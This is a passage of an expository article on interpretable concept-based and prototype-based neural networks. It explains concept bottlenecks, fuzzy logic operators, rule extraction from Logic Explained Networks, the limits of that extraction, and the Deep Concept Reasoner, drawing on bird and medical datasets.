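# Concept-based and prototype-based neural networks that yield logical rules

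## Concepts, prototypes and rules: the basic parts

Concept-based and prototype-based neural networks are classifiers whose last steps a person can follow. An ordinary image classifier turns pixels into a label through millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why it chose that label. A concept-based network first translates the picture into named properties such as "yellow forehead" or "long beak". A prototype-based network compares the picture with examples it stored during training. Both then use a weighted sum, a decision tree or a logical rule to get the label from these properties or comparisons. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 papers on concept-based networks, 2 from 2020 and 50 from 2025.

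Concepts, prototypes and rules can each be used to identify a yellow-headed blackbird in a photograph. The species is a North American marsh bird whose male is black with a bright yellow head. A concept-based network might give "yellow forehead" a value of 0.95, "black body" 0.9 and "white belly" 0.05, then weigh these and a hundred other values to pick the species. A prototype-based network might find that the patch around the head closely matches a stored patch from another blackbird photograph, and add that match to the species' score. A rule can be built from either concepts or prototypes. In *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021) extracted this rule from a network trained on bird photographs: the bird is a yellow-headed blackbird if and only if its forehead is yellow and its primary colour is black.

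### The concept bottleneck model

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the concept-based design its usual form and its name. The model has two stages. The function g maps an input x, such as the pixels of a photograph, to k concept values, and the function f maps those values to a label. The prediction is therefore f(g(x)). The concept values form a "bottleneck" because f receives no other information about the photograph. Usually g is a large network and f a small one; for birds, Koh and colleagues made f a single linear layer. Researchers had already built face and animal recognisers this way in 2009, but networks trained directly from pixels to labels later overtook them in accuracy.

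For a yes-or-no concept, g produces a raw score, which the sigmoid function maps to a truth degree between 0 and 1. The function f can take these truth degrees as they are or rounded at 0.5, options that *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) calls "soft" and "hard". Barbiero and colleagues round the concept values before they extract a rule from the network.

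### Where concept labels come from

To train g, someone has to supply the correct concept values for the training pictures. Koh and colleagues used labels from radiologists, who had graded features such as bone spurs in knee x-rays, and from crowdworkers, who had described birds. Such labels cost money and most datasets lack them, so researchers have looked for substitutes. Knab and colleagues describe work from 2023 that takes concept labels from vision-language models, networks that are trained on images together with text and can judge whether a phrase fits a picture. Other methods find concepts in the data without labels, but someone then has to work out what each concept means.

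*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, by Wah, Branson and colleagues, describes the dataset used in most of the experiments on birds. CUB-200-2011, or CUB, holds 11,788 photographs of 200 species, about 60 for most species. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marked 15 body parts in each photograph and filled in 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups. The group "belly colour", for example, has 15 options.

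The attribute labels are noisy because each came from a single crowdworker, and workers could disagree about whether a belly was red or rufous. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half the photographed crows had black wings, every crow got the label "black wings". They then kept only the attributes present in at least 10 species after the vote, which left 112. Barbiero and colleagues followed a similar procedure and ended with 108.

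As a side effect of this cleaning, every training photograph of a species carries the same concept labels after the vote, so the labels describe the species rather than the bird in the picture. A brown female blackbird is labelled black if most photographs of her species show males. An f trained on true concept values therefore receives at most 200 different inputs, one per species, and comes close to learning a lookup table.

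A second caution about CUB, which Caltech gives on the dataset's page, is that its images overlap with ImageNet, the large photo collection on which researchers commonly pretrain image networks. Koh and colleagues started from a network pretrained this way. Absolute accuracies on CUB may therefore be somewhat inflated, though comparisons between models with the same starting point should be less affected.

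### Three ways to train it

Each training example consists of an input x, its true concept values c and its label y. Write L_Y for the penalty on a wrong label and L_C for the penalty on wrong concept values, summed over the concepts. Koh and colleagues compare three schemes:

- Independent: g minimises the sum of L_C(g(x), c) over the training examples, and f separately minimises the sum of L_Y(f(c), y). So f learns from true concept values.
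- Sequential: g trains as above and then stays fixed, while f minimises the sum of L_Y(f(g(x)), y). So f learns from predicted concept values, mistakes included.
- Joint: g and f together minimise the sum of L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ·L_C(g(x), c), where the number λ sets how much the concepts count.

As λ approaches zero the joint scheme turns into an ordinary network that ignores concept labels, and as λ grows very large it approaches the sequential scheme. On CUB the schemes gave these error rates:

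| Training scheme | Wrong species | Wrong concept values |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint (λ = 0.01) | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network, no concept labels | 17.5% | – |

The bottleneck reduced accuracy somewhat on birds, and joint training recovered most of the loss. It did not reduce accuracy on the knee x-rays, where the task was to predict a severity grade from 0 to 3. The root mean square error there was 0.418 for the sequential and joint models and 0.441 for the ordinary network.

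In the independent scheme, f is trained on perfect concept values but then has to work with imperfect ones, a mismatch that *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) points out. Joint training removes the mismatch but allows leakage, in which concept values carry information about the label beyond what their names mean. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found leakage in joint models.

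### Correcting a concept by hand

Because f depends only on the concept values, a person can overwrite one of them and run f again without retraining. Knab and colleagues describe a room classifier that wrongly detects a bed with a strength of 0.8. When the user sets "bed" to 0.0, the prediction changes to "living room". Such an edit changes only a value inside the model. If swelling accompanies arthritis without causing it, correcting the model's value for "swelling" can still improve the predicted grade.

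Koh and colleagues simulated an expert by replacing predicted concept values with true ones. On the x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. When all ten were corrected, the independent model did best, as expected, since its f was trained on true values. But in a joint x-ray model with λ at 0.01, where the concepts had drifted from their intended meaning, using the true values made predictions slightly worse. Corrections also helped less when f was linear than when it was a small multi-layer network, and Koh and colleagues say they do not know why.

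The procedure is clumsier on birds. In the sequential and joint models, f takes the raw scores, which have no natural value for "true". Koh and colleagues set concepts that hold to the 95th percentile of the training scores and those that do not to the 5th. They also corrected whole groups of concepts at once, since a birder who names the wing colour answers every wing-colour question. Correcting several groups raised accuracy substantially. But the correct value for each concept came from the majority vote on that concept for the bird's species, so each correction revealed part of the answer. Koh and colleagues call these results optimistic.

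### Prototypes

A prototype is a learned vector that the network compares with new inputs. It is usually tied to a training example or a patch of one. The closer the match, the more evidence the prototype adds for its class.

In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) trained ProtoPNet, the best-known network of this kind, on CUB with ten prototypes per species. Given a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the network produced a similarity score of 3.954 for a stored clay-coloured sparrow's head and 1.447 for a stored Brewer's sparrow's head. These scores can exceed 1, so they are not yet truth degrees.

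Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, count prototypes as one type of concept. In a rule, though, prototypes are harder to interpret than concepts that a person named beforehand. A prototype has only a picture, so the reader must guess whether the match concerns the colour of the head, its shape or the twig behind it. However, ProtoPNet needs no attribute labels, only the species names.

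### The logic in the rules

A literal is a concept or its negation as it appears in a rule. Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning*, offer a small example with the concepts "soft", "round" and "yellow":

banana ↔ ¬round ∧ yellow

The sign ¬ means NOT, ∧ means AND, ∨ means OR, and ↔ means "if and only if". "Soft" does not appear because bananas can be soft or hard. The implication a → b is false only when a is true and b is false, so it is equivalent to ¬a ∨ b. The arrow's direction matters because "human → hands ∧ head" lists what every human has, while "nose ∧ lips → human" gives a condition that is enough to recognise one. The sign ↔ asserts both directions, which makes the blackbird rule a strong claim that excludes every brown female.

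A formula is in disjunctive normal form, or DNF, when it is an OR of ANDs of literals. Any function of yes-or-no concepts can be written this way by listing all combinations of concept values in a table, keeping the rows where the answer is yes, joining the literals of each row with AND, and joining the rows with OR. For example, "exactly one of a and b" becomes (a ∧ ¬b) ∨ (¬a ∧ b).

DNF also lets rules for single inputs be combined into a rule for a whole class. Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Explained Networks*, illustrate this with pictures of people. The rule for a photograph of a face might be nose ∧ lips, and the rule for a person seen from behind might be feet ∧ hair ∧ ears. Neither rule covers all humans, but joining them and others like them with OR gives a rule for the class "human". Class rules can get long. In the experiments of Barbiero and colleagues, the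 rule for even digits had 50 literals, because each of its five cases affirms one digit and denies the other nine.

### AND, OR and NOT for values between 0 and 1

Networks produce truth degrees such as 0.6, and ordinary logic has no entry for those. Fuzzy logic extends the operators. A t-norm is a function T(a, b) that plays the part of AND. It must not depend on the order or grouping of its inputs, must never fall when an input rises, and must satisfy T(1, a) = a. With NOT a = 1 − a, the matching OR is 1 − T(1 − a, 1 − b). van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, compare many versions, of which three recur constantly:

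| Version | a AND b | a OR b | NOT a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | 1 − a |
| Product | a·b | a + b − a·b | 1 − a |
| Łukasiewicz | max(a + b − 1, 0) | min(a + b, 1) | 1 − a |

If all inputs are 0 or 1, the three agree with ordinary logic and with each other. In between they can differ a good deal. Consider an invented class rule that allows for both sexes of the blackbird:

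(yellow forehead ∧ black body) ∨ (yellow throat ∧ ¬black body)

Suppose the truth degrees are 0.6 for "yellow forehead", 0.6 for "black body" and 0.7 for "yellow throat", so that "¬black body" is 0.4.

| Version | Male case | Female case | Whole rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(0.6, 0.6) = 0.6 | min(0.7, 0.4) = 0.4 | max(0.6, 0.4) = 0.6 |
| Product | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | 0.36 + 0.28 − 0.1008 ≈ 0.54 |
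| Łukasiewicz | 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2 | 0.7 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.1 | 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 |

With the same rule and concept values, the bird passes a cut-off of 0.5 in Gödel and product logic but fails it in Łukasiewicz logic. The gap widens for longer rules. An AND of ten literals, each at 0.9, comes to 0.9 in Gödel logic, about 0.35 in product logic and 0 in Łukasiewicz logic.

Simplifying a formula can also change its value when truth values lie between 0 and 1. In ordinary logic, (person ∧ nose) ∨ (¬person ∧ nose) reduces to "nose", and algorithms exist that simplify long DNF formulas in this way. But if "person" is 0.5 and "nose" is 0.8, the long formula gives 0.5 in Gödel logic, 0.64 in product logic and 0.6 in Łukasiewicz logic, while the short one gives 0.8 in all three. So if a network computes with the long formula, the simplified one does not describe exactly what it computes.

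The choice of operator also affects training, which adjusts a network in small steps based on how the output changes with each input. The output of Gödel's AND changes only with its smallest input, and the output of Łukasiewicz's AND doesn't change while a + b is below 1. Van Krieken and colleagues found many well-known operators "highly unsuitable" for learning, and got their best results from mixed sets of operators that break some of the usual laws of logic.

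### Rules that describe and rules that compute

The same written rule can describe one network's predictions and produce another's. In the first case, the network computes its answer through its weights, and someone later finds a rule that gives mostly the same answers, so the rule's answer can sometimes differ from the network's. In the second, the network makes its prediction by evaluating the rule, so the two always match.

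Explanations added after training are the clearest case of rules that describe a network. Ciravegna and colleagues' networks can be used this way: they run beside an opaque classifier and learn to imitate it, and the rules then describe the imitating network. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, object that such explanations often fail to capture how the original network processes its inputs.

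Even a network designed to be explainable can come with a rule that only describes its predictions. The network of Barbiero and colleagues makes predictions with its weights, while its rule comes from a table of rounded values. The rule and the network agreed in 99.9% of cases on the bird data but in only 79.1% on intensive-care records. These results do not support the claim by Ciravegna and colleagues that rules extracted from such networks "will perfectly match the classifier predictions".

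The Deep Concept Reasoner, which Barbiero and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead generates a rule for each input and evaluates it on the truth degrees to get its prediction. ProtoPNet also computes its prediction directly, but from a weighted sum of similarities rather than a logical formula. In both models, only this last stage is transparent. How g computes 0.6 for "black body" is as opaque as in any other network.

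### Why a list of concepts is not enough

Many explanation methods only rank the concepts that mattered most. Barbiero and colleagues object that such a ranking doesn't show how the network combines them. A rule does, and anyone can test it on new data. A rule can also expose a fault quickly. In an example from Ciravegna and colleagues, the rule snow ∧ tree ↔ wolf reveals that too many of the training pictures of wolves contained snow and trees.

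Suppose a ranking puts "yellow forehead" and "black body" tied for first. The network might answer yes when both concepts are true, when at least one is, or when exactly one is. Each of these formulas treats the two concepts alike, so the ranking doesn't show which formula the network uses. Now suppose both concepts are set to true and a birder corrects "black body" to false. The answer changes from yes to no if the network requires both, stays yes if it requires at least one, and changes from no to yes if it requires exactly one.

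## Reading a rule off a trained concept network

One way to get a rule is to train a concept network, run it on the data, and write down which combinations of concepts lead to which answer. Ciravegna and colleagues turned this into a general procedure in 2021, with networks built for it called Logic Explained Networks (LENs). A LEN serves as f in a concept bottleneck model and has one output between 0 and 1 for each class. Training pushes each output to depend on only a few concepts.

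The concept values can come from an image network, as they do for birds, or from a table of records, once someone has sorted numbers such as blood pressure into "low", "normal" and "high". Users can also chain LENs, so that the outputs of one become the concepts of the next.

### The empirical truth table

After training, the extraction for one class runs as follows:

1. Run every example through the network and note its concept values and its output for the class.
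2. Replace each value with 1 if it is at least 0.5 and with 0 if it is lower.
3. Write the results as a table with one column per concept and a last column for the output. This is the empirical truth table.
4. Turn each row whose output is 1 into an AND of literals.
5. Remove duplicates and join the rest with OR to get a DNF formula.
6. Simplify the formula and keep only the most frequent rows, adding them while accuracy on separate validation examples improves.

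Ciravegna and colleagues work through a network that has learned "exactly one of c₁ and c₂", the function known as XOR. The input (0.2, 0.7) rounds to (0, 1) and the network's output rounds to 1, so this row becomes ¬c₁ ∧ c₂. The input (0.6, 0.3) rounds to (1, 0), again with output 1, and becomes c₁ ∧ ¬c₂. Joining the two gives

(¬c₁ ∧ c₂) ∨ (c₁ ∧ ¬c₂)

which matches XOR on all four combinations. However, the formula is false at (0, 0) and (1, 1) only because no positive row covers them. If the data held no example near (1, 1), the same formula would come out whatever the network did there.

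The last step matters because real tables contain odd rows. Suppose a network labels 100 photographs as yellow-headed blackbirds, and 80 of them share one row, 17 share another and 3 have a row produced by misreading the forehead. The procedure starts with the first row and adds the second if that improves results on the validation photographs. It leaves out the third if that row also matches grackles. Ciravegna and colleagues compare including such rare rows to overfitting. They also found that many examples share a row, which keeps class formulas shorter.

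The user chooses how much to keep, so two people can take different rules from the same trained network. Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021) released the procedure as software in *PyTorch, Explain! A Python Library for Logic Explained Networks*. According to PyTorch Explain's documentation page, *Logic explanations for entropy-based LENs*, the function for a single class by default combines the three top example rules and tries every combination of them. The function for all classes by default combines up to 1,000 without trying the combinations. Neither function simplifies the result unless the user asks.

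### Which way the arrow points

The formula φ comes from the table, but the arrow between φ and the class depends on the training loss. Ciravegna and colleagues offer three losses. Below, f(c) is the network's output for concept values c, and y is 1 if the example belongs to the class and 0 otherwise. Each sum runs over the training examples.

| Rule | Meaning | Loss to minimise |
|---|---|---|
| y → φ | Every member of the class satisfies the formula | Σ max(0, y − f(c)) |
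| φ → y | Everything that satisfies the formula is in the class | Σ max(0, f(c) − y) |
| y ↔ φ | Both | −Σ [y·log f(c) + (1 − y)·log(1 − f(c))] |

If the network outputs 0.7 for an example that belongs to the class, the three losses are 0.3, 0 and 0.36. If the example does not belong, they are 0, 0.7 and 1.20. The loss for y → φ penalizes only missed members, so it is zero for a network that always outputs 1, and the loss for φ → y penalizes only false positives, so it is zero for a network that always outputs 0. The one-way losses therefore need a further restriction on the network, such as removing its bias terms.

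The 2021 preprint calls y → φ an "IF rule" and φ → y an "Only IF rule", which reverses everyday usage, since "it is a blackbird only if its forehead is yellow" means y → φ. It also omits the minus sign from the third loss, the cross-entropy. Minimising the loss as printed would reward wrong answers.

Ciravegna and colleagues used the two-way loss in all their experiments with class labels, so their rules carry the sign ↔. The sign records what training aimed for, and the data may not bear it out. One network trained on intensive-care records yielded this rule:

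death ↔ stroke ∧ high age ∧ ¬atrial fibrillation

Taken literally, the rule means that no patient without a stroke dies within 28 days of admission. It is better to read such a rule as a rough classifier and check how often each direction holds.

### Keeping the table narrow

If the table included all 108 bird concepts, every AND would have 108 literals and almost every photograph could have its own row. The network therefore has to rely on only a few concepts per class. Ciravegna and colleagues compare three designs that reduce the number of concepts at different points in the network.

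The ψ (psi) network (2020) prunes every layer. Training adds an L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which drives small weights towards zero. Halfway through training, each unit keeps only a fixed number of its largest incoming weights, usually between 2 and 9. A unit with so few inputs has a small truth table, so rules can be extracted even for the hidden units. For XOR, one hidden unit can learn ¬c₁ ∧ c₂, another c₁ ∧ ¬c₂, and the output unit the OR of the two. But pruning limits the network's capacity. With two inputs per unit and one hidden layer, an output can depend on at most four concepts. Ciravegna and colleagues call the network hard to train and unsuitable for complex tasks.

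The μ (mu) network prunes only the inputs. It measures the size of each concept's outgoing weights, divides by the largest, and drops every concept that scores below 0.5. Its hidden layers stay unrestricted and have no rules of their own. Because all outputs must use the same remaining concepts, a task with many classes needs a separate small network for each class.

The ReLU network, whose units output zero unless their input is positive, removes nothing. For each example, the active units compute a weighted sum of the concepts, and a final function maps this sum to a value between 0 and 1. Rule extraction keeps the concepts with the largest weights. These weights change from one example to the next, so two photographs of the same species can get rules about different concepts.

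### The entropy layer

Barbiero and colleagues designed a first layer in which the concepts compete for influence while the network trains. Each class has its own weights in this layer, so blackbirds and albatrosses can depend on different concepts without needing separate networks. For one class, let w_hj be the weight from concept j to hidden unit h. The layer computes:

- Relevance: γ_j = Σ_h |w_hj|, the L1 norm of the concept's weights.
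- Share: α_j = exp(γ_j/τ) / Σ_l exp(γ_l/τ), a softmax, which turns the relevances into positive shares that add up to 1. The number τ is the temperature.
- Rescaled score: α̃_j = α_j / max_l α_l, so that the top concept scores 1.
- Input to the next step: α̃_j·c_j, the concept value scaled by its score.

Dividing by the largest share cancels the denominator of the softmax, which leaves α̃_j = exp((γ_j − γ_max)/τ). Only the distance from the top concept matters. For three concepts with relevances 4, 3 and 1, the scores are:

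| Relevance | Score at τ = 1 | Score at τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

A mask limits the truth table to concepts that score at least 0.5. It keeps one concept at temperature 1 and two at temperature 2. In general, it keeps a concept if its relevance is within 0.69·τ of the highest, since exp(−0.69) is about 0.5. The μ network's division would give scores of 1, 0.75 and 0.25 for the same three numbers, so two concepts would be kept.

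To widen the gaps, training adds the entropy of the shares to the loss:

total loss = classification loss + λ·Σ_classes H(α), where H(α) = −Σ_j α_j·log α_j

Entropy is highest when the shares are equal and zero when one concept has the entire share. For three concepts the maximum is log 3, or about 1.10. In the example, the shares at temperature 1 are 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035, with an entropy of 0.71. At temperature 2 they are 0.547, 0.331 and 0.122, with an entropy of 0.95. The weight λ can be tiny. The library's XOR example uses 0.00001 and produces the correct formula.

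Barbiero and colleagues chose an entropy penalty over an L1 penalty to reduce the number of concepts the network uses without severely impairing it. An L1 penalty applies to all weights, so it weakens useful concepts along with useless ones, and in the ψ network it does so in every layer. The entropy penalty depends only on how relevance is divided among the concepts. Adding 5 to all three relevances above would raise an L1 penalty but leave the entropy unchanged. A network can therefore use only a few concepts, keep large weights on them, and combine them in unrestricted later layers.

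However, the mask applies to the table but not to the network. At temperature 1, the concept with relevance 3 disappears from the rule, but the network still receives 37% of its value. If that concept changes the decision for some patients, the rule cannot show it.

### Accuracy on four datasets

The experiments of 2021 cover four tasks:

- MIMIC-II holds intensive-care records of 32,536 patients. The task is to predict from 90 features whether a patient survives 28 days.
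- V-Dem scores 202 countries between 1789 and 2020 on hundreds of political indicators. The task is to tell electoral democracies from other regimes.
- MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits. An image network identifies the digit, and the classifier decides whether it is odd or even.
- CUB is the bird dataset. The task is to name the species.

The table gives classification accuracy in percent. Bayesian rule lists are ordered if-then rules that a statistical procedure selects. The last row is for an ordinary network with no mechanism for producing rules.

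| Model | MIMIC-II | V-Dem | MNIST parity | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77.53 | 85.61 | 99.75 | 81.62 |
| Bayesian rule lists | 76.40 | 91.23 | 99.80 | 90.79 |
| ψ network | 77.19 | 89.78 | 99.80 | 91.92 |
| μ network | 80.00 | 90.40 | 99.83 | 92.21 |
| ReLU network | 80.11 | 92.08 | 99.88 | 92.29 |
| Entropy-layer network | 79.05 | 94.51 | 99.81 | 92.95 |
| Ordinary network | 77.81 | 94.53 | 99.72 | 93.10 |

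The entropy layer barely reduces accuracy compared with the ordinary network. Its lead over interpretable models varies by model. On CUB, it beats the decision tree by 11 points but the rule lists by only 2, although the rule lists took more than a day to train. The abstract published in June 2022 by AAAI, a large AI conference, claims higher accuracy than "state-of-the-art white-box models", meaning models whose workings people can read directly.

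Two of the tasks are of little use for comparing the designs. On MNIST, all seven models are within 0.2 points of each other, because parity follows directly from the digit and the remaining errors come mostly from the image network. On MIMIC-II, the differences are not much larger than the variation between test runs, which was 1 to 2 points for most models.

The spread is larger on V-Dem, where the μ network's rule was that a country is an electoral democracy if and only if it has free expression, free association, clean elections, elected officials and equality before the law. The rule is sensible, but V-Dem calculates its electoral index from several of these indices, so the network has partly recovered the definition of its label. The result is therefore a fair test of the extraction method, but it does little to show whether the method can discover anything.

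The CUB figure needs the most care because it is far above the 76% to 80% that Koh and colleagues reached with their bottleneck models. Koh and colleagues' image network was pretrained on ImageNet, while Ciravegna and colleagues trained a smaller one from scratch, which should make the birds harder to recognise. Ciravegna and colleagues define accuracy only as how well a classifier identifies the target classes. The natural reading is the share of photographs assigned to the right one of 200 species. The figure cannot be the average over 200 yes-or-no questions, since a model that always answered "no" would then score 99.5%.

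That reading fits the networks but is hard to reconcile with the decision tree's score of 81.62%. Ciravegna and colleagues limited their trees to five levels of yes-or-no decisions. A tree of that depth has at most 32 end points, so it can name at most 32 species, which make up about a sixth of the photographs, too few for that score. Either the limit did not apply to this figure, or the score is some other kind of average over species. The tree's extracted rules have an accuracy of 89.36%, although they agree with the tree in every case, so rule accuracy and model accuracy must measure different things.

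If the figure does refer to species, it may be high because the image network had already trained on the photographs used to test the classifier. Its concept values would then be nearly perfect, and the classifier would only have to look up one of 200 attribute patterns to name the species. Either way, 92.95% is useful for comparing the models in the table with each other, but it is not evidence that a LEN recognises birds better than the bottleneck models of 2020.

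### One row, two answers

Rounding can discard information that the network's output depends on. Fioravanti, Giannini and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Explanation of AI Classifiers by Categorical Explaining Functors*, give an example with the function min(1, x + y), which is the Łukasiewicz OR. The input (0.2, 0.2) gives 0.4, which rounds to 0, while (0.2, 0.4) gives 0.6, which rounds to 1. Both inputs round to (0, 0), so the same conjunction, ¬x ∧ ¬y, is paired with an output of 0 in one case and 1 in the other.

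Suppose x and y are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The row (0, 0) then has output 1 half the time, and the other three rows always have output 1. If the procedure turns every row with a positive example into a conjunction, all four rows enter the formula, which makes it true of every input. Leaving out the row (0, 0) gives x ∨ y, a more sensible rule that still disagrees with the function on one input in eight. No choice of rows does better, because no formula over the rounded values can separate (0.2, 0.2) from (0.2, 0.4).

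Fioravanti and colleagues state exactly when the problem does not arise. Let δ be the rounding function. A function f is coherent at x if

δ(f(x)) = δ(f(δ(x)))

A function is coherent if rounding its inputs first does not change its rounded output. Gödel's AND, the minimum, is coherent for all inputs with a cut-off of 0.5. Łukasiewicz's AND can fail this test. For two inputs of 0.6 it gives 0.2, which rounds to 0, but if both inputs are first rounded to 1 it gives 1. Training a LEN does not guarantee coherence, but the problem is smaller when the concept network gives values close to 0 or 1, because rounding then changes little.

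The problem gets worse when a method chains rules through several layers, as the ψ network does. Fioravanti and colleagues construct a case with two units. Given an input of 0, the first unit outputs 0.2. The second unit outputs 0 for an input of exactly 0 and 1 for anything larger, so the network outputs 1. But the first unit's rule records 0.2 as 0, and the second unit's rule maps 0 to 0. The chained rules therefore give the wrong answer, 0, even though each correctly describes how its unit treats inputs of 0 and 1.

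Fioravanti and colleagues prove that coherent functions stay coherent when chained, and they propose two repairs for incoherent ones. One adds an extra input that settles the ambiguous cases. The other substitutes a coherent function's output wherever the original function is incoherent. Both repairs make the rules harder to interpret, because the extra input has no name and the substituted output belongs to a function the network does not compute. They also prove that repairing each part and then chaining can give a different result from chaining first and then repairing. They tested their constructions on synthetic logic problems, so we don't yet know how often real concept networks are incoherent.

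Another solution is to let the rule depend on more than the truth degrees. The later Deep Concept Reasoner, by Barbiero and colleagues, does this by generating its rules from concept embeddings.

### Combinations the data do not contain

Fifty concepts have about 10¹⁵ possible combinations, but CUB has only 11,788 photographs. A table of five concepts has only 32 combinations, and the data may well cover most of them. Some rules are longer, though. The μ network's rule for the black-footed albatross has about ten literals, and so about a thousand combinations. Each of the 200 species has at most one true pattern, so most of the thousand can appear only when the image network makes a mistake.

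The formula still gives a value for every combination, and that value is "no" wherever no positive row applies. The network may output "yes" for some of these combinations, but the table would not show it because it records only the network's outputs on the examples it received. When a birder corrects a concept value by hand, as described earlier, the result can be a combination that no photograph produced, and the extracted rule is then a poor guide to the network's output.

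Missing combinations also make some rules look stranger than they are. The ReLU network's rule for the same albatross requires a medium-sized bird whose bill is neither all-purpose in shape nor black, and whose wings are not multicoloured. Three of the four literals are negations, and none describes a trait typical of an albatross. A rule like this can work only by excluding the other 199 species in the dataset. It would probably fail if the dataset included a few hundred more species, while the network's own answers on those birds could be better or worse than the rule's.

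### Rules over features without names

LENs need named concepts, which Barbiero and colleagues call the main limitation of their framework. Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, drop the requirement and build rules over the units inside an ordinary trained network. The user picks a layer. For each unit in it and each class, the method searches for a threshold t that best separates the class from the rest, as measured by

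purity(t) = share of the class at or above t + share of the other examples below t

A threshold has a purity of 1 if it doesn't separate the class from the other examples at all, and 2 if it separates them perfectly. If 90% of sad messages lie above the threshold and 80% of the others lie below it, the purity is 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7. The method keeps the units with the highest purity for the class and treats "this unit is at or above its threshold" as a yes-or-no condition, which Geng and colleagues call a hidden predicate.

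The procedure then resembles the empirical truth table, except that it collects the patterns from the examples of each class. In an example with four predicates, five inputs have the patterns 1111, 1110, 1110, 1101 and 1101. These give three different conjunctions, whose OR simplifies to p₁ ∧ p₂ ∧ (p₃ ∨ p₄). Because real predicates also fire on examples of other classes, a decision tree then condenses the formula and drops conditions that do not help.

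Working on one layer at a time avoids the older practice of extracting rules for every layer and substituting them into each other, which becomes very slow as networks grow. On MAGIC, a set of 19,020 simulated telescope records, NeuroLogic took 17 seconds and produced 6 conjunctions, while the older method ECLAIRE took 240 seconds and produced 392. Both were 84.6% accurate. On an artificial XOR task with eight irrelevant inputs, however, NeuroLogic was less accurate than CGXplain, at 89.6% against 96.7%.

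Another test used DistilBERT, a language network with six layers and about 66 million weights, trained to sort Twitter posts into anger, joy, optimism and sadness. Rules from the first layer classified 38.92% of the posts correctly. Accuracy rose with each layer and reached 80.58% at the sixth, compared with 80.59% for the network itself. Similar accuracy does not prove that the rules and the network agree on each post, since they could make different mistakes. The sixth-layer rules are compact for a network of this size, with between 20 and 38 conjunctions per emotion and four to six conditions in each conjunction.

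A reader can't interpret a condition such as "unit 212 is above 0.4" on its own, so Geng and colleagues try to tie each predicate back to the input, a step they call grounding. For tables of numbers, they train a small decision tree or search for a short formula that predicts when the unit fires. For text, they mask a word and check whether a conjunction that was true becomes false. In the first two layers, the main sadness rule depended largely on words such as "the", "of" and "when", but in the last layer it depended on "sad", "lost", "depression" and "nightmare".

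This gives the predicates approximate names but loses a good deal of information. Geng and colleagues used the recovered words to detect sad posts and measured the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of sad posts found with the share of flagged posts that are sad. The words scored 0.499, which is better than the 0.297 of EmoLex, a standard emotion dictionary, but modest compared with the network's performance, even allowing for the different measure. Masking also shows only that a conjunction depended on a word in a particular post. For example, "never" is one of the ten top words for sadness, but the unit is unlikely to represent the concept "never".

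A rule can match a network closely and still be of little use to a reader if its conditions lack reliable names. A birder can look at a photograph and object that the forehead is not yellow, but a person reading a Twitter post can't tell whether unit 212 should be off, and so can't check or correct that condition by hand. Geng and colleagues describe grounding for other tasks and networks as an open challenge that needs "collective efforts from the whole research community".

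## Networks that write or choose a rule and then apply it

NeuroLogic's hidden units have no names. Concept embeddings have a milder version of this problem, because each embedding belongs to a named concept but the individual numbers in it have no meaning. If the embedding of "yellow" begins with 2.3, 0.3 and −3.5, a reader cannot tell what the 0.3 stands for.

Researchers put up with this because embeddings raise accuracy. The Concept Embedding Model of 2022 computes two vectors for each concept from the input, C⁺ for when the concept holds and C⁻ for when it does not, and mixes them according to the truth degree p:

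embedding = p·C⁺ + (1 − p)·C⁻

Both vectors come from the whole input, so they can carry details that p leaves out. In *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024) measured how much this can help on MNIST-Addition, a task in which networks add two handwritten digits. Each image had ten concepts, one for each possible digit. Removing the concepts for 0 and 1 cut the accuracy of a concept bottleneck model with a multi-layer f from 97.4% to 72.5%, while the Concept Embedding Model stayed at about 93%.

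### Writing a rule from embeddings

The Deep Concept Reasoner, which Barbiero and colleagues presented in 2023, tries to keep both the accuracy and the readable concepts. It uses the embeddings only to write a rule for the input at hand, and then evaluates that rule on the truth degrees. Each class has two small networks for writing rules, and both read the embedding of one concept at a time:

- The role network outputs φ, which is 1 if the concept should appear as it is and 0 if it should appear negated.
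- The relevance network outputs ψ, which is 1 if the concept belongs in the rule and 0 if it does not.

Let c_i be the truth degree of concept i. In Gödel logic, which Barbiero and colleagues used, the model computes:

- Literal: ℓ_i = min{max(1 − φ_i, c_i), max(1 − c_i, φ_i)}
- Prediction: ŷ = min_i max(1 − ψ_i, ℓ_i)

The literal is the fuzzy version of "φ_i if and only if c_i". It equals c_i when the role is 1 and 1 − c_i when the role is 0. An irrelevant concept contributes a 1, which cannot lower the minimum. In the banana example, the object is soft, yellow and not round:

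| Concept | Truth degree | Role | Relevance | Literal | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| soft | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| round | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| yellow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

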